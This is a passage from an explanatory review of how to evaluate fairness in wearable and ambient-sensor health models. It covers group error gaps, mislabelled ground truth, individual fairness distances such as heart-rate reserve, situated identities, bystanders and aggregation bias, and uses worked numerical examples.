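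Ferrara and colleagues propose replacing the cut-off with a significance test, which takes sample size into account but does not show whether a gap is large enough to matter. After Dang and colleagues adjusted one of their models, the gap in true positive rates between income groups fell from 25 to 9 points. The remaining gap met their fairness standard of at most 10 points but was still highly statistically significant. A significance test can therefore flag a trivial gap in a large sample and miss a serious one in a small sample.

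It is more informative to set the largest acceptable gap in advance, based on the consequences for patients, and then check whether the whole interval falls within that limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed limit. If the limit for missed depression were 10 points, the result for the invented app would be inconclusive even though its observed gap is zero.

### Heart rates, activities and alarms

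For a model that outputs a number, the simplest measure is the difference in average error between groups. The average size of the errors does not show whether the model's outputs are too high or too low. The average signed error does, but it would be zero for a watch that reads heart rate 10 beats per minute too high half the time and 10 too low the other half, so the analyst needs both averages.

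Absolute and percentage errors can rank groups differently. If a breathing monitor is off by 3 breaths a minute for adults who take 15, and by 5 for infants who take 45, the error for infants is larger in absolute terms but smaller as a percentage (11% compared with 20%). The choice of measure should depend on which errors would change someone's care.

Bounded group loss, which Alekh Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2019, sets an upper limit on every group's average error instead of requiring equality:

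average error in group a ≤ limit, for every group a

This suits sensors because a team cannot meet the requirement by making readings worse for the group with the best ones. A related practice is to report the error of the worst-off group. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) does this with squared error, and also reports R², the share of the variation in the true values that a model explains. R² is harder to compare across groups because it depends on how much the true values vary within each group. If the average squared error is 4 in two groups, R² is 0.9 where the true values have a variance of 40 but 0.5 where they have a variance of 8, so the model looks worse for the second group even though its average squared error is the same.

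Evaluating a model that distinguishes several activities requires a true positive rate for each activity in each group. Suppose a model recognizes 95% of sitting and 60% of walking in everyone. Its overall accuracy is 91.5% for a group that sits 90% of the time and walks the rest, but 77.5% for a group that splits its time equally between the two. The type of error also matters, since mistaking a fall for lying down is more dangerous than mistaking standing for sitting.

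For alarms, the false positive rate per window bears little relation to what users experience. A fall detector that examines a new window every 10 seconds makes 5,760 decisions in a 16-hour day, so a false positive rate of 0.1% produces nearly six false alarms. Someone who wears it for eight hours gets about three. The developer can also lower the rate by cutting the same recording into shorter windows, which adds true negatives without removing any alarms. Counting false alarms per day of wear and the share of actual falls detected avoids both problems. Several positive windows from one stumble should count as one alarm.

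Disparities can also change over time, and an average may hide this. If an app misses 10% of depressed women and 30% of depressed men in winter, and the reverse in summer, the yearly rates could be equal even though the app serves one group badly in each season. Analysts should therefore calculate the gap for each period. Measures that depend on the base rate can change even when the detector does not. If depression among the men in the example rose from 15% to 30% during an exam period, the disparate impact ratio would rise from 0.66 to 1 with no improvement in the app.

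### What a gap can mean

A model may perform unequally across groups because it is worse than it could be for one of them, or because the groups differ in ways that no model could overcome. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) work out what to expect from the best possible model under different assumptions about how the groups differ. The examples in the table are invented.

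| How the groups differ | Example | Best possible model |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: different signals, but the same signal carries the same risk | Older people leave home less, but staying in predicts depression equally well at any age | Performance can differ; comparing people with similar signals removes the gap |
| Outcome shift: the same signal carries a different risk | Staying in means working from home for one group and low mood for another | Performance can differ; the model needs to know the group |
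| Label shift: the condition is more common in one group but looks the same | More women than men are depressed, with the same effect on sleep | Equal error rates if the model doesn't use the group |
| Presentation shift: the condition is equally common but looks different | Depression makes one group sleep more and another less | Performance can differ; the model needs to know the group |

The depression app at the start of this section is an example of label shift. If its developer added sex as an input, the predictions would probably become more accurate overall, but error rates would no longer match between the sexes. Equalizing error rates is therefore a different goal from making the best predictions for each group.

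Pfohl and colleagues suggest a check that separates some of these cases. The analyst reweights the whole population to resemble the group in some respect, such as its signals, and then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population and on the group. Suppose a sleep tracker is wrong 5% of the time on calm nights and 20% on restless nights, whatever the wearer's age. If 80% of younger people's nights are calm and 40% of older people's are, the error rates are 8% and 14%. Reweighting the whole population to have the older group's mix of nights raises its error rate to 14% as well, so the mix of nights explains the whole gap.

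Even so, the model may do badly on restless nights because its developers recorded too few of them, and a better model might reduce the error to 10%. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their check cannot distinguish a poorly fitted model from an inherently harder task. Attributing the gap to restless nights helps a team decide what to fix, but not whether the gap is acceptable, because older people get less accurate sleep reports whatever the reason.

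They tested the method on simulated data and on US census records, where the inputs explained more of the performance gaps in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance. Sensor data may be harder to handle because, if an analyst can almost always tell a person's group from their voice or way of walking, the groups hardly overlap, leaving few comparable people to reweight.

Some gaps in error rates between groups come from the cut-off alone. Sutariya and Petersen found that a chest X-ray model's false positive rate for "no finding" differed between racial groups, but its ability to rank healthy patients above sick ones did not differ significantly. The groups had nearly the same ROC curve, but the shared cut-off put them at different points on it, so they had different balances of missed cases and false alarms. A team that looked only at the error rates might have started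 collecting more images instead of first checking the cut-off.

### When the labels are wrong

All these comparisons rely on ground-truth labels, which for depression often come from a questionnaire. Suppose that 40 of the men in the example are depressed, but 10 of them deny their symptoms and the dataset records them as healthy. The app flags 24 of the 30 men who admit their symptoms and one of the 10 who don't. Its recorded true positive rate for men is still 80%, equal to the women's, but its real rate is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%.

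Now suppose a better app flags eight of the 10 men who deny their symptoms. Its actual true positive rate for men is 80%, and its actual false positive rate is still 10%. But those eight men count as false positives under the labels, so the measured false positive rate for men is 14%. An auditor using these labels would object to this app but approve the worse one.

Labels can distort the comparison even if the questionnaire is equally accurate for everyone. Dang and colleagues report that the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression screen, has a sensitivity and specificity of 88% at the usual cut-off. In the original example, the questionnaire would label about 70 women as depressed, 53 of them correctly, and about 47 men, 26 of them correctly. A perfect detector tested against those labels would seem to find 76% of the women's cases but only 56% of the men's.

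The other labels in the four depression datasets had weaknesses too. The French students first answered four screening questions, and a clinician assessed only the students whose answers suggested depression, so any cases the questions missed were labeled healthy. The UK Biobank labels came from hospital diagnoses and self-reports, which can miss people who never sought help. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels may be wrong but do not study the problem.

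Pfohl and colleagues note that an analyst cannot detect biased measurement from the observed data without knowing how the bias arises. A team can investigate the bias by giving clinical interviews to a random sample from each group, including people whom both the questionnaire and the app classify as healthy. Interviews are expensive and clinicians can be biased too, but even a modest sample would show whether one group's questionnaire answers are less reliable than another's.

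## What would it mean to treat similar people alike when they are known only through sensors?

Individual fairness compares people two at a time, so it doesn't require groups or ground-truth labels. But it does require a way to measure how alike two people are, and a sensing system may have little data about its users except their signals.

### The condition and its two distances

The condition comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Later papers add a constant, c, and require for every two people x and x′:

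D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ c × d(x, x′)

As before, d is the distance between the people and D the distance between their outputs. The constant c sets how quickly outputs may change as people become less alike, and in the original version it is effectively 1. A team has to fix c in advance, because for any finite set of people who all differ, any model passes if c is large enough. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) therefore counts a model as fair only if c is at most 1.

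For a yes-or-no alert, the simplest D is the difference between two people's chances of getting one. If those chances are 1% and 3%, D is only 0.02, although one person is three times as likely to get an alert. Dwork and colleagues also offer a D that uses the logarithm of the ratio, which here is about 1.1. For rare events such as falls, this second D shows large relative differences that look trivial under the first.

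The choice of the distance d matters even more, because the same model can pass under one d and fail under another. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) objects that the definition shifts responsibility for fairness from the model to the distance. If the distance depends on sex or race, even indirectly, a model can meet the definition and still discriminate. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying the distance is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They want it to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator or a civil rights organization to propose it.

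### Two people at 100 beats per minute

Suppose a watch reads 100 beats per minute (bpm) for two people. One has a resting heart rate of 50 and the other of 75, and both have a maximum of 190. Heart-rate reserve expresses a reading as a share of the range between a person's resting and maximum rates:

(heart rate − resting rate) / (maximum rate − resting rate)

This gives 50/140, or 36%, for the first person and 25/115, or 22%, for the second. The second person's heart rate would have to rise to about 116 bpm to reach 36%. The table compares the first person at 100 bpm with the second at 100 and 116 bpm.

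| Similarity measure | Second person at 100 bpm | Second person at 116 bpm |
|---|---|---|
| Raw heart rate | Identical, so outputs must match | 16 bpm apart, so outputs may differ |
| Heart-rate reserve | 14 points apart, so outputs may differ | Almost identical, so outputs must nearly match |

An exercise app that gives credit above 110 bpm would reward the second person at 116 bpm but not the first at 100 bpm, even though their relative effort is the same. That is unfair if similarity is measured by heart-rate reserve, but not if it is measured by raw heart rate. An app that gives credit above 30% of reserve would reward the first person at 100 bpm but not the second at the same heart rate, which is unfair if similarity is measured by raw heart rate.

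The choice between raw heart rate and heart-rate reserve should depend on the task. Reserve suits an estimate of effort. But doctors commonly define a fast resting heartbeat as one above 100 bpm for any adult, so a warning about that could reasonably use the raw reading. Reserve also depends on a maximum heart rate that software often estimates from age. If the second person takes a beta blocker that lowers their true maximum to 150 bpm, then 100 bpm is 33% of their reserve, and the two people are nearly alike after all.

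The condition that similar people be treated alike never requires outputs to differ. An app that gave everyone the same exercise score would satisfy it under any measure of similarity, so Dwork and colleagues look for the most useful model among those that meet the condition.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, prove that a system that sorts people into a few categories cannot treat all similar people similarly. With a cut-off at 30% of reserve, someone at 30.1% gets exercise credit and someone at 29.9% does not. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by randomizing, which here would make the chance of credit rise gradually with effort. That may be acceptable for exercise, but few people would want a fall alarm that leaves some alerts to chance. Showing the score instead of a category is more practical, but someone still has to decide at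 what score to call an ambulance.

### What the body does and what the sensor records

Friedler and colleagues separate the construct space, which contains the traits a decision should depend on, from the observed space, which contains what someone can measure. They define fairness in terms of the traits, but a model can use only the measurements. Treating people with similar measurements alike therefore guarantees fairness only if distances between measurements closely match distances between traits, an assumption they call "what you see is what you get".

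Sensors often break this assumption. Take an oximeter that reads 1.5 points too high on dark skin, the largest shift that Martin and colleagues found, and three patients:

| Patient | Skin | True saturation | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Light | 92% | 92% |
| B | Dark | 92% | 93.5% |
| C | Light | 93.5% | 93.5% |

B's readings are identical to C's and differ from A's. A model that treats B and C exactly alike meets the condition, but it gives B the care meant for a healthier patient. The same error can occur with movement sensors, because the wrist signal of someone who shuffles while walking may look more like another person's signal for standing than that person's signal for walking.

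Friedler and colleagues leave random noise that affects everyone equally to ordinary statistics, and use the term "structural bias" for distortion that is greater between groups than within them. A team can look for structural bias by recording people with both the device and a reference instrument, then checking whether people with similar reference readings also have similar device readings, especially when they come from different groups. No such instrument exists for depression, and questionnaires have distortions of their own.

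Structural bias also weakens the link between individual and group fairness. Dwork and colleagues proved that their condition leads to demographic parity if the groups are close together under d. For example, if every man in a population could be paired with a different woman at a distance of at most 0.05, the shares of men and women who get an alert could differ by at most 5 percentage points. A sensor that shifts one group's signals increases the distance between the groups, which allows a larger difference in alerts even if the groups have the same traits.

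### Candidate measures

Heart-rate reserve is an example of a personal baseline, which compares people with their own usual range before comparing them with anyone else. This cancels errors that are constant for one person, such as a watch that always misses a third of its wearer's steps. But it can hide lasting problems. If one person has slept five hours a night for years and another has just dropped from eight hours to five, both are short of sleep, but only the second shows a change from their baseline. A baseline also takes time to establish, and people who seldom wear the device may never provide enough data.

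Time-series alignment compensates for differences in speed. Two recordings of the same movement at different speeds soon stop lining up, so comparing them moment by moment makes them look unrelated. Dynamic time warping stretches and squeezes the recordings to fit each other, then adds up the remaining differences. The sequences 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 0 have a distance of zero because the method can match the single 1 in the first sequence with both 1s in the second.

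Warping signals in time would help a system recognize slow and brisk walking as the same activity. In a breathing monitor it would be a mistake, because 15 and 30 breaths a minute could look almost identical, and treating similar people alike would then require almost identical outputs. Warping also leaves the strength of the signal unchanged, so a shuffling walker's peaks would still be much lower than a brisk walker's. Rescaling every signal to the same height would fix that, but it would also amplify the noise from a wrist that is not moving.

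A neural network can learn to represent each window as a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists can serve as d. *Reducing Label Dependency in Human Activity Recognition with Wearables* (2025) describes a network that learns to keep the features a window shares with its five nearest neighbors and disregard personal variation. The method was meant to reduce the need for labels, but it might also produce similar representations for people with different bodies doing the same activity. However, it finds the neighbors using features of the signal, so if a shuffling walk has other people's standing as its nearest neighbors, training will make the two look even more alike.

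People can judge similarity too. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young obese person and an old fit one, who differ in obvious ways but may have a similar risk of stroke. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, collect such judgments by asking whether one person is more like a second person or a third. Their method learns from the answers, which may include mistakes, how much each feature should count in the distance between two people. They then trained classifiers to be fair under the learned distance, and the classifiers' fairness scores under the true distance differed by less than 1%.

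However, a computer generated the answers using a distance measure that the team had chosen at random, and the data were tabular or synthetic. The method also used about half of all possible questions, which for 120 people means more than 400,000 answers.

Few experts could judge how similar people are by looking at accelerometer traces. Cardiologists can compare ECGs, and Dwork and colleagues mention AALIM, a project that searched for similar heart patients using ECGs, heart sounds and ultrasound videos, though it did not provide a measure of distance between patients that they could use. For most signals, it would make more sense to ask about the people, for instance by showing an expert videos of three walkers or asking wearers how hard a climb felt. Dwork and colleagues also suggest letting users choose which attributes a service may consider, but warn that other data can reveal an attribute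 the user has excluded.

*Individual Fairness under Uncertainty* (2023) uses only the order of the distances between people, not their exact values. The people most similar to a patient should also have the predicted risks closest to that patient's. This suits human judgments of similarity, which are often comparisons, but a model can get the order right while giving similar people very different predictions. For example, the ranking is perfect if a patient's predicted risk is 10% and the three most similar people, starting with the most similar, have predicted risks of 80%, 85% and 90%.

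### Very few tests

No one seems to have published a test of Dwork and colleagues' condition on signals from wearables or ambient sensors. Research on medical AI provides little evidence to use instead. Every study included in the systematic review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* assessed group fairness. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that researchers apply individual fairness measures inconsistently and that no single measure stands out.

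This is difficult partly because the usual tests don't work on sensor signals. *SenSeI* (2020) describes tests that change the race, gender or marital status in a census record and check whether the prediction stays the same. An accelerometer trace has no such field to change, so an engineer would have to simulate the trace that a different body would produce on the same walk.

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, propose a score that could be tried on sensor data once a team has chosen a distance:

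score = |a person's prediction − weighted average prediction for similar people|

The score is the difference between a person's prediction and a weighted average of the predictions for similar people, or neighbors, with more similar neighbors getting more weight. If an app gives someone a 40% chance of insomnia and the weighted average is 15%, the score is 0.25. This shows which individuals to investigate, but opposite differences can cancel out. For example, a person at 50% whose two equally similar neighbors are at 10% and 90% scores zero. Anyone with no neighbors also scores zero, so the only wheelchair user in a dataset could appear to be treated perfectly. Zhao and Ng therefore also report how many people have neighbors.

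A team testing a sensing system would also have to decide whether x is a person or a window of sensor data. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta and Henzinger, 2025) proposes software that observes a model in use and raises an alarm when similar inputs have led to dissimilar outputs. If the software ran on one person's smartwatch, it could compare only that person's windows, so it would detect erratic behavior by the model but not unfairness between people.

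If an update changes how a watch scores sleep, similar people will also get different scores before and after it. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) compares two rules for decisions made over time. Under the strict rule, each decision must be consistent with past and future ones. Under the looser one, a decision is compared only with earlier ones, so last year's users were not treated unfairly just because similar people get a better model this year.

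### What "awareness" means

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues use "awareness" to mean knowing how similar people are. *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics*, a study of step goals, cites their principle but uses the name for a model that receives sex, age, health conditions and other sensitive attributes as inputs. The study describes this as defining similarity by demographics. But giving a model these inputs does not limit how much its outputs can differ for similar people, which is what Dwork and colleagues' condition requires.

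The bias the team found in this "aware" model is therefore not evidence for or against individual fairness, and the team measured it with a ratio that compares groups. Zhang and colleagues describe the principle as treating similar individuals similarly, but they don't propose a distance measure for sensor signals either.

### Errors person by person

Even without an agreed measure of how similar two people are, a team can check how well a model works for each person. It can calculate each person's error separately and report the median, the average for the tenth of people with the largest errors, and the share of people whose error exceeds some limit.

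Suppose two step counters are tested on ten men and ten women, and each counter is wrong by 10% on average for both sexes. The first is wrong by 8 to 12% for everyone. The second is wrong by 5% for 18 people and by 55% for one man and one woman. Comparing average errors by sex would reveal no difference between men and women for either counter. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) reports that systems in use treat individuals inconsistently even when their aggregate measures look acceptable.

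Averages over predictions can hide such people. *Evaluating Fairness in Self-supervised and Supervised Models for Sequential Data* (2024) predicted deaths in intensive care from time series and averaged over all predictions without grouping them by patient. This probably mattered little there, because the data covered about 42,200 stays by 33,800 patients, so most patients had only one stay. It could matter more for a watch, which makes thousands of predictions about each wearer.

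However, error estimates for individuals are noisy. If 100 people all have a true error rate of 10% and the team has 20 independent labeled windows from each, about four of them will show an error rate of 25% or more by chance. The team should therefore record the people with the highest error rates again before concluding that the model works poorly for them. It should also count missing outputs, because a person who gets no readings from the watch will have no recorded errors.

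Improving results for the users a system serves worst is different from treating similar people alike. A model that gives everyone the same sleep score meets Dwork and colleagues' condition but may be badly wrong for many of them. Conversely, if two people slept equally well and a watch overrates one by 10 points and underrates the other by 10, their errors are the same size but their scores are 20 points apart. Measuring each user's error also requires ground truth for that person, which individual fairness does not.

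Once a team has confirmed which people the system serves worst, it can ask what they have in common. They may share an attribute that nobody thought to record, or they may simply have worn the device with a loose strap.

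## Which groups and which situations should be compared?

Most teams that compare groups at all do so by gender or age. Researchers in human-computer interaction recommend choosing categories to suit the setting and the people affected. In *Illuminating the Unseen*, Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues (2024) applied this advice to phones and wearables that infer people's behavior, and tested it on two existing datasets.

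### Categories that come from the setting

The approach draws on value-sensitive design, which combines three kinds of investigation, repeated as a product develops. Conceptual work identifies the people a system affects and what matters to them. Empirical work checks these ideas by interviewing or observing those people, and technical work examines how the design helps or harms them. Suppose a university plans an app that screens students for depression. Conceptual work might identify students with night jobs as a group the app might misjudge. Interviews might then show that these students sleep in two short blocks, and a technical check might find that the app counts only the longer block.

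A situated identity is a characteristic that matters in a particular setting. For example, whether students are the first in their family to attend college matters at a university, where these first-generation students have higher rates of depression, but it probably doesn't matter for a step counter sold to retirees.

Zhang and colleagues also introduce the term "situation-based harm" for worse performance caused by the device, the place or the conditions of use. For example, a model trained mostly on iPhone data may work badly on Android phones, which reportedly cost less than half as much and are more common among people with less money.

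### Depression in college students

The first test used the *GLOBEM Dataset* (2022), which covers 497 students at a US university. They took part for ten weeks in one or more springs between 2018 and 2021. Phones and Fitbits recorded their sleep, movement, location and phone use, and a questionnaire at the end of each term showed who had at least mild symptoms of depression. About 38% of all participants were first-generation students and 24% were immigrants.

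Zhang and colleagues ran eight published depression detectors on each year's data. They compared accuracy, false negative rates and false positive rates by gender, race, sexual orientation, immigration status and first-generation status. Every detector had a statistically significant gap for at least one of these attributes. The two most accurate detectors tended to have fewer gaps. One of them had only one, a difference in false negative rates between first-generation and other students in the 2020 data.

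The papers behind the detectors mostly considered age and gender, if anything, and none described consulting users. *Illuminating the Unseen* only partly follows its own advice. Its categories come from published research on who becomes depressed, and it reports no interviews with the students. It lists device type as a situation worth checking but gives no results for it.

The detectors showed fewer gaps in 2020 than in other years. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pandemic may have outweighed the other differences between students. A simpler possible explanation is that 2020 had the fewest participants (137), so a gap of the same size was less likely to be statistically significant.

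### What the numbers in the tables are

The main table of results does not show how large any gap was. Its caption describes the entries as adjusted p-values, but almost all of them are exactly 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 or 0.05. The appendix explains why. To limit false findings, the team used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with its own cut-off:

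cut-off = (rank / number of tests) × 0.05

With five attributes, the cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The table lists these cut-offs, so an entry of 0.01 means only that the attribute had the smallest p-value of the five. A reader who mistook the entries for p-values would conclude that every detector was biased on every attribute, which the team does not claim. The original table marks significant results in red, which shows where the team found gaps but not how large they were or which group fared worse.

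Six of the eight detectors also worked poorly for everyone, with balanced accuracy between 50% and 61%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, and a detector that guesses scores 50%. One detector scored exactly 50% on the 2019 data, and its entry for all five attributes is 0.03 for both error rates. We would expect this if the detector gave every student the same answer, because the five attributes would then tie and share the middle rank. Such a detector would be useless, but it would satisfy equalized odds perfectly because its error rates would be identical in every group.

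### Telling the model who is a first-generation student

Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove the more accurate detector's one gap, in false negative rates, by adding first-generation status as an input. That gap disappeared, but new gaps by gender appeared in the 2021 data, in both accuracy and false positive rates. They write that fairness by sexual orientation also seemed to suffer, although their tables show no new significant gap there. They conclude that reducing harm for one group can create it for another, and that developers must therefore decide whom to prioritize.

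The appendix repeats the experiment with all eight detectors, and the results are less encouraging. In six of them, adding first-generation status increased the number of significant gaps in both error rates for first-generation students. With one logistic regression model, a gap in accuracy disappeared in one year, but gaps in false positive rates appeared in all four years.

Depression was more common among first-generation students in some years, so a model that can identify them probably flags them more readily. This catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms, and the two effects can cancel out in overall accuracy. The intervention therefore helped first-generation students in the detector chosen as the main example, but it did not reliably equalize their error rates.

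### A classroom at the wrong temperature

The second test used data from 23 pupils aged 15 to 17 at a private school. For four weeks they wore wristbands that measured movement, pulse, skin temperature and sweating. They also filled in 291 questionnaires about how engaged they felt in class and whether they wanted the room warmer, cooler or unchanged. A model used the wristband and weather data to predict three kinds of engagement on a scale from 1 to 5.

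The average squared error for emotional engagement, which includes a sense of belonging, was 0.631 when pupils were comfortable, 0.822 when they wanted the room cooler and 0.742 when they wanted it warmer. Their square roots give typical errors of about 0.79, 0.91 and 0.86 points, so the differences are modest.

Zhang and colleagues call the error for comfortable pupils significantly lower (p = 0.011), but the test compared signed errors, not their sizes. On average, the model underrated the engagement of comfortable pupils by 0.16 points. It overrated engagement by 0.14 points for pupils who wanted the room cooler and by 0.24 for those who wanted it warmer. A teacher who relied on these predictions could overlook pupils who were losing interest because they were too hot or cold.

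The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The study made 45 such comparisons across temperature, gender, courses and classrooms. Six had p-values below 0.05, where chance alone would produce about two. Applying the correction from the first study to all 45 would leave none significant.

The study found no significant gender gap, but it had only 13 girls and 10 boys. For emotional engagement, the margin of error on the gender gap was about ±0.35 points, larger than the 0.29-point difference between comfortable pupils and those who wanted a cooler room. The effect of comfort could be estimated more precisely because comfort changes from lesson to lesson. Of the 23 pupils, 22 were comfortable at least once and 20 wanted the room cooler at least once, so most could be compared with themselves.

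The classroom results are harder to interpret because some classes were very small. The largest difference was for the Room 41 language class, which had two pupils, and another language class had three. When the team gave the model each pupil's language class, the difference for Room 41 shrank from 0.72 to 0.24 points and was no longer significant, while the difference by thermal comfort stayed the same. But a pupil in the Room 41 class can only be one of two people, so the model may have learned how those two tend to answer questionnaires.

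Zhang and colleagues suggest that errors linked to temperature could harm poorer people, who are less likely to have air conditioning. This is possible, but data from one private school cannot establish it. In a later dissertation, *Towards Human-Centered Behavioral Sensing for Student Support* (2025), Zhang treats the cause as uncertain and mentions chronic illness, medication and differences between classrooms as possible explanations.

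### Disability

The first study left out a planned comparison of students with and without disabilities because there were too few disabled students. According to Zhang, the dataset includes 21, 22 and 16 disabled students for 2019, 2020 and 2021, and has no figure for 2018.

An error rate for so few people would have been very uncertain, but reporting it with a confidence interval would at least have shown readers how badly a detector might be failing disabled students.

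Who counts as disabled is also unclear. Zhang cites a finding that only 17% of college students with learning disabilities use help from their college, compared with 94% in high school, so a list from the disability office would miss most of them. For a study of online learning, Zhang's team therefore put two kinds of students in one group: those who described themselves as disabled, and those who had serious symptoms of depression and anxiety and had used mental health services. The group had 28 of the 142 students. This definition would be a problem when testing a depression detector, because membership in the group would depend partly on being depressed.

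"Disabled" is too broad a category for motion sensing, since a blind student and a student in a wheelchair move in very different ways. Wheelchair users also differ from one another. Li and Carrington (2026), in *Not Just Pockets*, surveyed 91 in the United States about where they carry their phones, and interviewed 15. Besides pockets and bags, people kept phones between or under their legs, beneath the seat, on an armrest or beside the joystick of a power chair. Their choices depended on what they could reach, the type of chair and where they were.

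Developers usually test step counters with the phone in a trouser pocket or near the waist, and the counters can fail without warning when the phone is elsewhere. A team that only compares wheelchair users with everyone else might find a gap without learning why. If the team also records where each person carries the phone, it can tell whether the gap comes from how people move or where the phone is. Li and Carrington cite research that improved activity recognition by up to 40% by accounting for the phone's position.

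### What people object to

Interviews can reveal categories that do not appear on a demographic form. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care* (Kostick-Quenet, 2026) reports interviews with 102 people about sensors and software that infer patients' mood and behavior. The interviewees were 20 adolescents, 20 of their caregivers, 20 clinicians, 21 developers and 21 scholars of ethics, law and policy.

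Some interviewees pointed out that not everyone shows distress openly, so a system that looks for outward signs would miss people who keep it to themselves. These people could be of any age, sex or race, so a comparison by those attributes might not reveal the problem. Patients and caregivers were more likely than other interviewees to worry that software would miss the social and cultural reasons for someone's behavior.

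Other objections were unrelated to accuracy, and equal error rates would not resolve them. Patients might feel forced to accept monitoring to get care, and clinicians might believe the software over the patient. The study proposes that patients and clinicians agree in advance on what to monitor, when a reading should lead to action, and what to do if the patient disagrees with the reading.

Asking one group about another's concerns is risky. Eighteen of the 20 caregivers raised possible harms to patients, but only four of the 20 adolescents did. All 20 caregivers and 16 adolescents raised privacy concerns. These counts reflect what came up in conversation and do not measure how strongly people felt. The caregivers were an unusual group, since 18 of them were women and 18 had at least a bachelor's degree.

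Researchers who build these systems know of other failures, although they may not see them as fairness problems. Zhang interviewed 14 researchers in five countries about their past studies, and only one brought up fairness without being asked. When Zhang raised it, several described cultural differences. One had tried to detect stress in Korean office workers from their keyboard use, but the workers typed gently even when angry. Another researcher recalled a person with dementia who mistook a bedside sensor for chocolate and tried to eat it. Others said that people with regular routines are easier to model, and that participants change their behavior at first because they know they are being monitored.

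### People who never chose the sensor

*Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) uses the term "bystanders" for people whose data is collected by a device they neither own nor meaningfully control. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) divides them into visitors, people who live in the home (such as relatives and tenants), and outsiders (such as neighbors and passersby). Children are often bystanders in the home where they live, since a parent usually chooses the device and its settings.

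Care workers, nannies and cleaners have particular reason for concern because their employer often owns the sensor. For *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK who encountered smart cameras or speakers both at work and at home. At work, their employers controlled the devices, some of which could detect crying or draw conclusions about behavior. Employment agencies made it harder to object because contracts were vague and the agencies tended to side with employers in disputes.

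Errors can harm these workers. If a camera mistakes a toddler's excited shouting for crying, the parents may blame the nanny. This would look like a minor nuisance in a test that counts false alarms per household, but the nanny could lose her job. Developers should therefore also find out who is blamed for each kind of error.

Removing the camera does not necessarily protect bystanders. *Understanding Perceived Utility and Comfort of In-Home General-Purpose Sensing through Progressive Exposure* (Jain, Xu and colleagues, 2024) followed 12 people through laboratory demonstrations and a month with a box of sensors at home. When participants looked at the recordings, they could link unusual patterns to a visitor or a pet. Their views on comfort and usefulness also changed as they saw more of the data, so an interview before installation may not show what people will think after living with a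 sensor.

These studies deal mainly with privacy and control, and none of them compares a sensor's error rates for residents and bystanders. Such a comparison would be useful for a fall detector, because a visiting grandparent can fall too. But a cleaner may not want a system to recognize her as well as it recognizes residents, because greater accuracy could give her employer a more detailed record of her day. For bystanders, it may be more important to measure how much the system infers about them and whether they can refuse.

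Manufacturers tend to leave this to the buyer. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) found that major brands' privacy policies, if they mention bystanders at all, usually do so in obscure disclaimers meant to make the owner responsible. The policies offer almost no practical help with meeting that responsibility.

### Too many categories, too few people

Adding more categories soon makes the groups too small to test. Five yes-or-no attributes make 32 combinations, so the 155 students in the 2018 depression data would average about five per combination, and not all of them would be depressed.

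Merging small groups makes the statistics easier but the results less informative. Zhang and colleagues compared White students with everyone else. More than half of the students were Asian, and each year's data included only three to six Black students. A finding of no racial gap would therefore mostly mean that a detector worked about as well for Asian students as for White students, and would be almost no evidence of how well it worked for Black students.

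The objection is weaker for situations, because one person can provide data in several of them. A team can ask the same 20 people to carry a phone in a pocket, in a bag and under a wheelchair seat. This can separate the effect of the phone's position from differences between people, though it does not show how well the system works for people unlike those 20.

Some groups are small only because nobody tried to recruit them. Li and Carrington found 91 wheelchair users through online communities and disability organizations, more than four times the number of disabled students in any year of the depression data. To do so, they had to screen 693 survey responses and discard 602, mostly because the responses appeared to come from bots, were duplicates or gave inconsistent answers. A study that also had to collect weeks of sensor data would cost much more per person.

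A team can find some failures without a large sample. If a phone under a wheelchair seat registers nothing when the user pushes the wheels, a test with one person can show that the software has a problem, though not how many people it affects. Interviews can help the team find such cases and choose a few comparisons before it looks at the results. Limiting the comparisons in this way also reduces chance findings. But interviews take participants' time, and Zhang and colleagues warn against asking too much of the people whose needs developers have neglected.

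## Should different people get different models?

Comparing groups may reveal aggregation bias, where the same behavior means different things in different groups. Suppose that in one group, 60% of the people who mostly stay home are depressed, compared with 20% of those who go out. In a second group of the same size, the figures are reversed, perhaps because its members go out mainly to exhausting jobs. If half of each group stays home, then across both groups 40% of the people who stay home are depressed, and so are 40% of those who go out. A model trained on both groups would learn that staying home is unrelated to depression. Neither better sensors nor balancing the data would help, since the groups are already equal in size.

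The obvious remedy is to give different people different models. Whether this works depends on how much people differ and how much data each model gets.

### Opposite signs of depression

In *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) looked for such reversals in 650 US adults with Android phones. For 16 weeks, an app recorded location and screen unlocks, which the team also used to estimate sleep. Every three weeks, participants answered the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression questionnaire. A model then used two weeks of phone data to predict whether a person's score would reach 10, a common cut-off for clinically significant depression.

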